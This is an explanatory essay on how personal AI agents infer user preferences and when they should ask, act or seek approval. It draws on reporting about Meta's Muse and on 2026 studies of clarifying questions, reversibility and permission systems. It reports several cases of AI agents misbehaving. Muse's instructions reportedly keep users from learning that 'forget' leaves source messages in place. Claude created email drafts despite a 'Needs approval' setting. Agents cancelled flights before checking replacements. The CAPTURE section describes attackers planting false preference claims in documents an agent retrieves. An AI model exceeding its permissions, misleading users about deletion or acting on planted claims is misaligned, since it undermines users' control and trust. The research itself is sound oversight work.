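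The profiles also cover people other than the user. Karan Joshi, an independent security researcher, obtained Muse's internal instructions by asking the agent to copy out its files, and shared them with WIRED. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*, the instructions describe "a page for every person in the user's life", including colleagues and people the user merely follows. Each page can cover the person's history, what they and the user have in common, and ways to strengthen the relationship. Infobae adds that Muse may record birthdays, shared savings goals and past arguments. The instructions do include a sensible rule that Muse should stick to the evidence and treat an invented detail as worse than a gap.

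Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, told WIRED that any useful agent needs context about the user and the people around them. With that context, Muse can recognise, for example, that an invoice came from the plumber who worked on the bathroom. Meta did not dispute TIME's findings either, and said that Muse remembers information users choose to share. That defence applies to details about a plumber, but it is weaker for a goal the user never stated and so did not choose to share.

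Users can view Muse's files and session logs in the app's file browser and export copies, which gives them a fuller record than a digest would. TIME found the profiles there, and Meta's AI division cited this access as a sign of transparency. But according to Xataka's *Muse es el nuevo agente IA de Meta*, TIME described the browser as something for advanced users and doubted that most people knew about it. An agent can therefore keep a record that users are free to read without ever drawing their attention to it.

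Even people who find the files may not read them closely. Jonathan Bell opened Muse's "memory" file for Wallpaper*'s *Extended musings on Meta Muse* and compared reading about someone's conversations with an AI to hearing about their dreams. Asking the agent is much easier. When Amanda Caswell of Tom's Guide asked Muse what it knew about her and her family, it mentioned only her job, where she lived, three children and a "soccer family". She had connected few accounts, so Muse may have known little more, but an agent's answer is also a summary, and it depends on what the agent includes.

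Letting users correct the record later assumes that it describes them, so no summary for the user can solve the problem of errors in the pages about other people. Users know whether they themselves eat meat, but they are much less reliable on whether a colleague holds a grudge. The colleague could answer that, and would suffer if Muse treated a misunderstanding as a feud, but can't see the page.

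Muse's inferences can also affect how often it consults the user. Shah told The Indian Express that purchases and messages sent on the user's behalf always need explicit approval, but that other permissions adjust as Muse learns what someone wants. It begins cautiously and may later act without asking. A conclusion such as "this user doesn't need to be asked about calendar changes" is itself a persistent inference, and if it is wrong, the user has fewer chances to notice.

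Meta also promises that people can tell Muse to "forget" things, but TIME found that this doesn't necessarily remove the original message containing the information. Similarly, deleting a memory entry in ChatGPT or Gemini doesn't necessarily delete its source. OpenAI explains this on its help page, but Muse's internal instructions tell the agent not to highlight the distinction. Some users will therefore believe they have deleted something when they haven't.

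### The golf photographs and the divorce

Two examples in the Hindustan Times article help test whether a summary would reveal an error before it did harm. The first is a hypothetical from Google's blog, in which Google's system sees hundreds of photos of a man at a golf course and assumes that he loves golf. He is only there for his son, and he has to tell the chatbot that he doesn't like the game.

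If "loves golf" appeared under interests in Gemini's summary, he would see the mistake immediately. But it might not appear there. Engadget describes the summary as a product of past chats, and Gemini can also draw on Google's other apps while it answers, so a guess based on photos could shape a holiday plan without ever appearing in the summary. Even if the guess did appear, he would learn of the error from the next holiday plan unless he read the summary first.

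This error does little harm. An unwanted golf resort in a list of suggestions is easy to notice and refuse, so correcting the error afterwards is reasonable. The type of correction matters more than its timing. If he only deleted the entry, hundreds of photos would still support the same conclusion, and he would add more every weekend. Telling the system "I go to watch my son" would give it a better explanation of the photos.

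The other example involves a real user, Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah who had told a chatbot about his wife and three children. After the couple separated, he had to tell the chatbot so that it would leave her out of a future trip. It then kept bringing up the divorce. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that the divorce might be stretching him thin, and when he complained about a frustrating day at work, it attributed that to the divorce too.

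A summary could have helped him correct the outdated record of his marriage, if he had thought to open his settings during a separation. It would have done little about what followed. The entry would have read something like "recently divorced", and he would have left it alone because it was true and the chatbot needed it to plan trips. The problem was that the chatbot made a new, temporary inference in each conversation that the divorce explained whatever he was talking about. Neither a list of stored facts nor an advance review of every lasting inference would have caught that.

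Once he had seen the pattern, hiding would have suited him better than correcting or deleting, because the chatbot would still have known not to plan a trip for two. But hiding is crude too, because he wanted the chatbot to bring up his circumstances at some times and not at others. He told the newspaper that he values being reminded how much he is dealing with. He ended up using separate chatbots for separate parts of his life, and an anonymous mode for sensitive topics.

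Del Rosario could see what was happening because the chatbot mentioned the divorce every time. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, worries about influence that the chatbot doesn't mention. In the article's example, someone mentions being stressed about money, and weeks later a chatbot steers them towards higher-paying jobs over ones that might suit them better. The advice looks sensible, so the user has no reason to open a summary. A list of sources under the reply might include the old conversation about money, but the user would check the list only if they doubted the advice.

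## The case for asking only when the answer is worth the interruption

Asking before payment would catch a wrong guess about the company card that advance review and an editable summary would both miss. But the Lisbon assistant could also ask about the walking distance, the breakfast and the length of its replies, and the user would soon be doing most of the assistant's work. The third view therefore limits an agent to questions whose answers are worth the interruption.

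Eric Horvitz made an early version of this argument in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), about interfaces in which either the person or the software can take the next step. He argued that software should choose between acting, asking and doing nothing by weighing how likely and how bad the possible outcomes are.

Suppose an assistant reads an email about a dinner and could add it to the calendar. Say an unwanted entry wastes 2 minutes of the user's time, a missing one wastes 10, and a question takes half a minute. If p is the probability that the user wants the entry, adding it wastes 2(1 − p) minutes on average, and doing nothing wastes 10p. The assistant should do nothing if p is below 5%, add the entry if p is above 75%, and ask in between. Both limits depend on these times, so no single level of confidence is right for every action.

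### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the improvement an agent can expect in its decision once it has an answer, before subtracting the cost of asking. It is the expected utility of the best action after the answer minus that of the best action now, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it like this:

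V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here θ is something the agent doesn't know, such as whether the trip is for work, and b(θ) is the probability it assigns to each value of θ. U(θ, a) is the utility of action a if θ is true, so V(b) is the expected utility of the best action under the agent's current beliefs. For each answer y the user might give to question q, the agent calculates V again with the beliefs b_y it would then hold, and weights the result by how likely that answer is. It asks the question only if VoI(q) is greater than the cost of asking, c.

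Suppose there is a 10% chance that the trip is private, and that the user would need 60 minutes to sort out the charge with their employer if a private trip went on the company card. Booking on that card without asking then loses the user an average of 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes. Reading and answering a one-line question takes about 12 seconds, or 0.2 minutes, so asking saves 5.8 minutes on average if the answer removes the error.

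The numbers would have to change a lot to reverse this. With the others held fixed, the assistant should book without asking in any of these cases:

- The chance of a private trip is below about 0.3%.
- The user could put the mistake right in less than 2 minutes, perhaps because the hotel lets guests change the card afterwards.
- Asking costs more than 6 minutes, perhaps because the user is in a meeting and the room may sell out.

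The answer is also worth less when the agent has a safer option. If the user could pay personally and claim the money back in 5 minutes, the personal card would be the better choice without asking. The expected loss, and so the value of the answer, would be 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 minutes. If the agent assumes that the user prefers short replies, with a 20% chance of being wrong and a follow-up question that takes half a minute, the expected loss is only 0.1 minutes, so asking isn't worthwhile.

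Other harms are hard to express in minutes, such as an awkward message to the hotel about the user's separation. The formula also gives no value to asking whether the agent should hold a true inference, unless the designer counts the user's discomfort in the utility. A calculation based only on better bookings would therefore leave out the objections that Monteiro and colleagues' participants had to accurate inferences.

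### Estimating the value with a language model

Someone has to supply the probabilities. Dong and colleagues get them from the language model itself, in a loop that runs before each action:

1. The model states how likely it thinks each possible need or preference is.
2. The agent considers a few candidate questions, each with a fixed set of answers such as yes and no.
3. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each possible need would answer, which gives the probability of each answer.
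4. The model imagines receiving each answer and revises its probabilities, and the agent finds the best action under them.
5. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, then starts again. If no question is worth its cost, the agent acts.

The designer still decides how good each outcome is and how much a question costs.

The approach was tested with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In a game of twenty questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In a medical version, based on real conversations between doctors and patients, it had to choose among 15 diseases for a reward of 10. In a flight task, it saw five of a user's past choices and had to say which of three new flights the user would prefer. In a shopping task, details were removed from the requests, so the user asked only for "a t-shirt" without giving the colour,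 brand or size.

The competing agents never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked whenever the model chose to, or asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. By the researchers' count, the new method matched or beat the best of these, after tuning, in 18 of 20 conditions. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14 on the two guessing tasks combined, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Asking as many questions as the rules allowed scored slightly higher, at 14.40, which isn't surprising with such a small penalty. On the flight task, the new method needed about 1.5 questions to earn the same reward that a fixed schedule earned with four.

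The method did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. On the guessing tasks with Gemini, it scored 5.01 against the best competitor's 3.65 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, but 1.38 against 2.28 at a penalty of 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. An agent that correctly judged the value of its questions should not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so Gemini probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The models' probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals. The method depends on whether the model can recognise its own doubtful assumptions, which is a separate problem.

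The experiments simplify the user too, by applying the same penalty to every question, although people presumably lose patience as the questions add up. The agent also picks from a fixed list of actions, whereas a travel-booking assistant has to generate the options itself.

### Informative questions that change nothing

An agent with a confidence threshold keeps asking until it is sure enough, regardless of what depends on the answer. In one pair of games from the experiments by Dong and colleagues, the agent with a 90% threshold asked 17 questions to identify an alpaca, while the value-of-information agent guessed correctly after eight. With a patient, the threshold agent reached 90% confidence after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent asked 13 questions and diagnosed constipation. It asked fewer questions than the threshold agent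 when a mistake mattered little and more when a mistake was serious.

A question can remove all uncertainty about something and still be worthless. Suppose only one hotel near the Lisbon venue has a room left. The assistant may not know whether the user prefers a bath or a shower. Asking would settle it, but the assistant would book the same room either way. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent would take the same action after every possible answer, the answer can't raise its expected reward. If the agent can switch to a better action and updates its beliefs correctly, the expected gain is zero or more, before counting the burden of asking. They also show that asking to reduce uncertainty is a special case of their method, in which the agent is rewarded only for being sure.

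The researchers compared their agent, REVOIR, with REIGN, a version that values only the reduction in uncertainty. They drew on a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, where the answer depends on which version the user means. A language model played the user. With a small Llama model and the most generous allowance for message length, REIGN asked 9.1 clarifying questions on average and scored 0.536 for correctness, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553.

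The gap in correctness is small, but so is the available range. The same model scored 0.495 without asking and 0.619 when given the reference answer. A cruder agent that took a vote among 20 attempts beat REVOIR with 0.564, but used more than three times as much computation. REVOIR's main advantage is that it gets similarly correct answers with less effort from the user.

### Acting first and letting the user correct it

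People often correct a mistake without being asked, and REVOIR takes this into account. It keeps five plain-language guesses about what the user meant, and the model scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. To estimate the value of asking a question, it simulates the user's answer under each guess and estimates how good its next action would be. Its estimate for acting at once includes the possible gain from a second attempt if the user corrects the first. It subtracts the user's effort in reading and writing the messages from both estimates, and asks only if asking has the higher value.

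In the Lisbon case, this would favour ordering the vegetarian breakfast and mentioning it in the reply, since the user can change it with one message. It would also favour asking before using the company card, because a later correction would arrive after the charge.

With the small Llama model and the same generous allowance, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions when its first answer was final. When the user could correct that answer, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its final answers were about as correct. With the tightest allowance, however, allowing corrections slightly raised the total number of questions and corrections, from 1.9 to 2.2.

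The researchers also tested REVOIR in simulated kitchens, where the agent had to cook while respecting preferences the user hadn't mentioned, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of the preferences of users unlike those in its examples. A model from earlier research, trained to ask questions, satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without any examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, about the same as an agent that always asked, while asking about one-eleventh as many questions.

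All of these users were simulated, and a small check with real people suggests that relying on users to correct errors has a weakness. Annotators read conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. In six of the 17 disagreements, they accepted an answer that looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. If users miss such errors in practice, an agent that counts on their corrections will ask too few questions.

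### When to ask, and who else is waiting

The value of an answer can fall while the agent works. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this on 84 tasks whose instructions lacked something important, with the agents unable to ask questions. They supplied the missing information 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, and compared the results with those of agents that had it from the start or never got it.

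On one benchmark of short tasks that require software tools, the timing mattered most for information about the goal, as measured by the share of tasks an agent completed at least once in three attempts.

| When the agent learned it | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
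| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that misunderstands the goal starts on the wrong work at once, while one that lacks an input can often do other parts of the task or find the input itself. The assistant should therefore find out whether the Lisbon trip is for work before it compares hotels, but it can leave the invoice address until later.

The full results from Gulati and colleagues don't support, as a general rule, their summary's claim that an answer past the midpoint of a task leaves agents worse off than no answer. On a set of programming tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. On a third benchmark, of office work, agents failed so often even with full instructions that timing made little visible difference. The safest conclusion is that delay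 can do serious harm on some tasks, especially if the agent has already done something irreversible. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, for example, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw agents cancel a flight before checking that a replacement existed.

On their own, the models asked late or not at all. In 100 office-work sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Their first questions came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures are better evidence of how hard timing is than of how current products behave.

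Questions also compete for the person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that work for one person, each missing one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records, continue work that doesn't depend on the missing piece, or wait, with or without a question pending. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. If an agent's search succeeds before the person answers, it withdraws its question.

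An agent with other work to do may have reason to ask the user sooner than an agent with nothing else to do, which might as well check the records first. If the agent still has hotels to compare, searching the records would delay that work, but the user can answer while the agent continues comparing. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the chance that the user has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work is added, and the agent is still right to ask.

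No score calculated for each question separately can always put the questions in the right order. Suppose task A is urgent, but the agent has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and the agent has only a 10% chance of finding its answer there. If those are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, B should go first, because the agent will probably find A's answer itself, leaving the person free for C. The fixed penalty per question that Dong and colleagues use therefore can't be quite right for someone with several agents, since each question also delays the others.

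Wang and colleagues propose estimating this delay by solving the problem exactly for each task and each pair of tasks. In 864 simulated cases, the resulting costs averaged within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18–31% below those of three standard rules for when to ask. But the model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the agents know how likely each search is to succeed. A personal agent would have to estimate those likelihoods, and can't be sure that its user will answer correctly.

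Developers' guidance makes similar trade-offs without numbers. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, told them to meet an ambiguous request with a robust answer or a safe guess where they could, stating assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. Models acting as agents for users with unclear goals were to be cautious about misunderstandings whose effects could not be undone. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It encourages Claude to find ways to ask while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and reversible, and to take special care before destructive actions.

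The formal methods above mostly leave out the option of stating an assumption without asking about it.

### When the record can't settle the matter

An agent can often avoid a question by looking more carefully at what it already has. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) argue in *CAPTURE* that this sometimes fails. In their example, an agent has recorded that its user likes detailed technical explanations. Six weeks later, the agent reads a sentence saying that the user now wants short summaries with no code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may be making a sarcastic remark about a long answer. Or an attacker may have planted the sentence in a document the agent retrieved.

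Many systems decide such cases by how recently something confirmed the old preference and by the channel through which the new statement arrived. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that uses only these two features. Against the most capable attacker they allow, the share of planted claims the rule accepts plus the share of genuine changes it rejects is at least 1 − δ. Here δ measures how different planted and genuine statements still look on those two features when the attacker imitates genuine statements as closely as possible. If δ is 0.7, a rule that accepts only 5% of planted claims must reject at least 25% of genuine changes.

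The attacker in this argument controls at least one source the agent reads, sees the conversation and knows how the defence works. It can't alter the model, read the agent's private memory or see what the agent currently believes. The limit also doesn't cover rules that use more of the history. Against an attacker with a fixed strategy, using the full history is never worse and can be better, but the proof doesn't extend this to an attacker who adapts. So the result doesn't show that a user's history can never settle the question.

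Asking gives the agent new evidence, and it is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of error by enough to outweigh the interruption. If the agent would be wrong 20% of the time without asking, and users answer wrongly 5% of the time, asking reduces the chance of error by 15 percentage points. The question is worthwhile if the interruption is less of a burden than a 15% chance of error.

The CAPTURE system asks the user when it is too uncertain about what to do with a new claim, rather than calculating whether the answer is worth the interruption. Its threshold allows at most one question in 12 interactions. On 480 simulated histories, planted claims influenced its responses 11.5% of the time, and it followed 83.5% of genuine changes. A filter that trusted only the user's own channel did worse on both, with 20.0% and 74.1%. The filter was especially weak when users pasted an attacker's text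 into the chat, since the text then appeared to come from the user. But an attacker who adapted to CAPTURE raised the success rate of planted claims to 24.7%, slightly above the filter's 22.1%, though the difference was too small to show reliably which did better. Most of CAPTURE's gains came from parts other than its questions. Removing the questions reduced the share of genuine changes it followed by only 3.6 percentage points.

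### One decision at a time

The main objection to these methods is that they mostly value an answer by its effect on the current decision, while a stored inference can affect many decisions. Dong and colleagues value an answer by the agent's next choice of animal, disease, flight or product, and REVOIR values it by the current request and looks only one step ahead. CAPTURE does deal with lasting preferences, but its threshold depends on how uncertain it is, not on how often it will use the preference or how much harm a mistake would do.

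The inferred preference for short replies shows the problem with deciding one message at a time. Without asking, the user can expect to lose 0.1 minutes per message, while a question takes 0.2 minutes, so the assistant is right not to ask before any single message. But the same calculation applies to every message, so the assistant may never ask, although the user could easily lose more time over a year than one question would have taken. Counting future uses would change the calculation, but the assistant would then have to predict how often it will rely on the inference and how long the inference will stay true.

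## The case for reviewing actions instead of inferences

If the user checks each action with serious consequences before the agent takes it, the agent doesn't have to predict how often it will use an inference. On the fourth view, the Lisbon assistant wouldn't need to show the user any of its five assumptions. It would stop once, before paying, and ask the user to approve "Book Hotel A, 140 euros".

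A wrong belief does little harm until the agent acts on it. The assumption that the user is vegetarian is harmless while it sits in a file, and starts to matter when the assistant orders breakfast. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, separates an agent's beliefs, which software can always discard, from its changes to the outside world, which software can only partly reverse.

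Actions are also easier to judge. A user can check a booking's place, date and price in seconds, but may not know whether they fear failure. The user can also review an action when nobody could have listed the inference behind it beforehand. The agent may have made that inference only a moment earlier, as with the company card, or may never have put it into words. In either case, the user can still stop the payment before the agent makes it.

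### Which actions need approval

An agent that asked before every action would interrupt the user even to open a web page. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe a common solution, the approval gate, which blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to the user. It sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. Software practitioners weigh much the same things when they grant permissions, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

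*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides reversibility into five classes and suggests a default policy for each. The last column applies them to the Lisbon trip.

| Class | What undoing the action takes | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act without asking | Comparing room rates |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state, if no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Editing the user's private itinerary |
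| R2, compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside body, or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Changing who can open the user's calendar |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can undo it | Never act without the user's authorisation | Telling the hotel about the separation |

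*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important criterion for automating an action because it "converts an error into a cost". A reversible error can still be serious, and Waghmare and Sufi don't treat reversibility as a substitute for severity. If the hotel refunds a private stay charged to the company card, the employer may already have seen the charge. A message telling the hotel an arrival time can't be unsent, but it hardly matters. The default policy would require approval for that message, so an agent needs to judge its impact to send it without asking.

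Undoing an action can also cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased any edits someone else had made in the meantime. It also isn't always clear which class an action belongs to. Sufi used AI assistance to rate 148 software tools, and only 75 of the ratings matched the project's own draft, while 67 were stricter. An action's class can also change over time, as when a hotel booking's free cancellation period ends.

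The workload of reviewing actions looks manageable. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary test runs of an agent, and their software would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run. However, a crude rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have produced almost exactly as many requests, so the software's finer sorting didn't reduce the number of requests in this test.

### Ways of giving permission

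In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users control what an agent may do. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Some of these systems ask about each action, some apply standing rules, and some leave the decision to a model. Some other agents ask the user to approve a plan.

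Approving each action gives the user the most direct control but also the most work. Four of the five commercial agents asked for this approval at least some of the time, compared with three of the 21 proposals. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that its permissions covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve these actions in advance. Its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, had no permissions to set and opened Gmail freely.

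By reviewing a plan, the user can approve several actions at once, before the agent spends time on the wrong goal. Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser, lets users edit its planned steps and still asks separately before doing anything irreversible. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people check Magentic-UI's work, found that many of an agent's assumptions arise at decisions that nobody can predict when approving the plan. A plan for a Lisbon trip might read "compare hotels near the venue, book one, send the confirmation". The user could approve all of it before the assistant reached the payment page and had to pick a card.

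Standing rules are meant to settle such decisions in advance, for instance by forbidding purchases over 200 euros. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people with no software background. Each participant supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, and another relied on a model's review. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

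The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person. But the share of the seven excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with individual approval and 14.5 points lower than with the model. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most of the excessive actions still came back to them for a decision. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show that the rules caused the weaker protection. But it suggests that many people would rather not judge a whole kind of action before they have seen the particular case.

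Automated review leaves that judgement to a model. In Codex, it is off by default and users can switch it on for a session. Claude's chatbot made the judgement less openly. Michael and Roesner set its permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but it sometimes created one without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. An unwanted draft does little harm, but the user had chosen a setting that was supposed to make the chatbot ask first.

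Michael and Roesner found no proposal that combined all three main aims of this research: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. The commercial agents were generally better at this, though Claude Cowork didn't let users withdraw a session's access to a folder once it had been granted.

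Some systems, including Muse in part, infer the permissions, so the user still has inferences to review. Five of the 21 proposals use the request or the surrounding context to predict what the user would permit, without letting the user specify anything. Two learn from the user's past approvals and refusals but give the user no way to prevent or reverse what they learn. *AC4A* (2026), another of the proposals, can also infer permissions from a request, but it lets the user review and edit them before they take effect.

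### The assumption behind the approval

Someone who approves "Book Hotel A, 140 euros" doesn't know that the assistant will charge the company card. That is right for a work trip but not for a private one, and the request looks the same either way, so even a careful user could approve the mistake. People who use agents on their own computers have a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 31 of them the approval request had shown a command without its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

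The assistant could include the assumption in the request: "Book Hotel A, 140 euros, on the company card, assuming this is a work trip". In *assumptions_made* (2024), Thacker proposed a standard field of that name, where a language model lists the main assumptions behind its response. Users could correct the list, and an agent that delegated work to another could check the list before relying on the result.

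In Thacker's *Unveiling AI's Hidden Assumptions*, a user asks an assistant to book dinner at Malone's next Friday. The assistant books a table for two adults at the downtown branch for 7:30 pm. The field then gives the reasons for these choices, which are that the wording suggested no children, this branch is closest to the user's home, and 7:30 is a typical time for dinner. These reasons are useful because they show the user at once which guess came from their own details and which from a general average.

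But the user reads the list only after the assistant has made the booking, which would be too late to prevent a charge to the company card. The list is also limited to what the model identifies as an assumption, because Thacker gets it by instructing the model to add a list to its answers. The model may treat the choice of card as an ordinary step in paying and leave it out.

Even a good list may not help people catch mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 employees of a large technology company answers from an agent, Magentic-UI, and asked whether each was correct. For half the answers, participants used a new display that listed the requirements of the task and the agent's assumptions, which the researchers had prepared by hand from the agent's account of its work. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. When they correctly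 rejected an answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

The new display also added highlights, links and check marks, so the lists of assumptions may not have caused either change. Participants checked answers to questions the researchers had chosen, and several expected the assumptions to be more useful in everyday tasks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports fewer unsafe approvals when reviewers could see the relevant evidence, but warns that a confident, incorrect summary could mislead them.

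Once the assistant attaches its assumptions to a request, the user is reviewing inferences again, but only those the action depends on. For the hotel, these would be the card and perhaps the walking distance, but not the preference for short replies. The list is therefore far shorter than one of everything the agent has stored.

### How long an action should last

A request for approval can also leave out how long the change should last. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether agents meet requirements that users expect but don't state. They built 205 scenarios around an iPhone simulated by a language model. Each began with a simple request and contained a hidden requirement. The agent couldn't ask the user, but it could discover the requirement by checking things such as the calendar or the current settings. An agent passed only if it met every criterion,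 such as checking for a backup before deleting a file.

The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, so the score doesn't measure everyday performance. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2-pro.

The researchers then examined 156 attempts in which an agent had met some but not all of the criteria. In 64% of requests where the user wanted a temporary change, the agents made no plan to undo it. The rate among all attempts may well be lower, since the researchers chose attempts that had partly failed. In one scenario, the user asks for less motion on the screen while editing a video, and the calendar shows that the session ends in two hours. The agents turn on Reduce Motion, which affects the whole phone, and leave it on. In another, the user wants fewer distractions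 while reading. The agents turn off the ocean sounds that the user normally plays and don't restore them.

Asking the user to approve the action wouldn't have prevented this. A user who saw "Turn on Reduce Motion?" would say yes, because that is what they wanted for the next two hours. An agent that sorts actions by reversibility might not ask, since the user can easily change the setting back. But a reversible action stays in effect until someone reverses it, and the user may have no reason to think about it again. If the Lisbon user has the assistant forward work email to a colleague during the conference, the colleague could still be receiving it in the spring.

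The request could include an end date, as in "Forward email to Ana until Friday evening". Software could also require an end date for every forwarding rule or grant of access, which would work even when the agent didn't notice that the user wanted something temporary.

### Influence without an action

An inference can shape an agent's recommendations, tone and ranking of search results for months without leading to an action the user could approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades agents' actions by reversibility and consequence, rates recommendations as fully reversible, but they stop being so once someone follows them. In Joshua Joseph's example, a chatbot steers a person worried about money towards higher-paying jobs. The chatbot only gives advice and the person applies for the job, so there is no agent action for an approval system to stop.

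Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a smaller example in an earlier round of their research. Participants asked Magentic-UI to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which changed the price, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. For a children's museum in Seattle, it consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. The museum's website showed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's required visitors to tick a box to claim residency. The agent apparently based its assumptions on the easiest path through each website, not on anything about the family.

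A supporter of reviewing actions could answer that the agent should also attach assumptions to advice, by adding "at non-resident prices" to the figure. That would work for the aquarium, but it is harder when an inference slightly changes hundreds of replies, none of which depends on it enough to justify a note. The user would have to look at the user model itself to find such an inference.

Approving actions also doesn't help people who object to the agent holding an inference even when it's accurate, as some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants did.

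## What happens when people are asked to review too much

The four views would have users review very different amounts, so the choice between them depends partly on how much people will actually read. There are several reasons not to go further and show users every inference for the sake of complete openness, including those the agent drops a moment later. Some of those reasons also limit the four views.

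### How long it would take

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 language models 900 personalised tasks each in the MirageBench benchmark. The 10,800 responses contained 143,616 claims about the user, or about 13 per response. At 12 seconds per claim, a user would need over two and a half minutes to review one response.

Reviewing stored inferences would add to this. In a pilot with longer conversations, most models added roughly 5 to 15 attributes to their profile of the user in each round. Someone who had ten such rounds a day would have 50 to 150 new attributes to review daily, which would take 10 to 30 minutes.

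The ten rounds and the 12 seconds are assumptions, but Yan's experiment on permission rules allows a rough check on the 12 seconds. Participants who had to approve each of 18 actions spent 142 seconds on them, or about 8 seconds each. Those who saw only the ten actions that a model referred to them spent 120 seconds, or 12 each, perhaps because the ten included all the questionable ones. Even at 8 seconds each, a user would have a lot to review.

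| Time per item | One reply (about 13 claims) | One day (50–150 stored attributes) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.1 minutes | 4–13 minutes |
| 8 seconds | 1.8 minutes | 7–20 minutes |
| 12 seconds | 2.7 minutes | 10–30 minutes |

The tasks probably inflate these figures. The models had to write things like a dating profile or a description of the user's flat from three facts about each user, which invites speculation. A request to convert euros into dollars would produce far fewer claims. About a quarter of the claims only repeated what the user had said, which leaves roughly ten inferences per response. The pilot involved only two invented users, and the models had instructions to keep earlier attributes.

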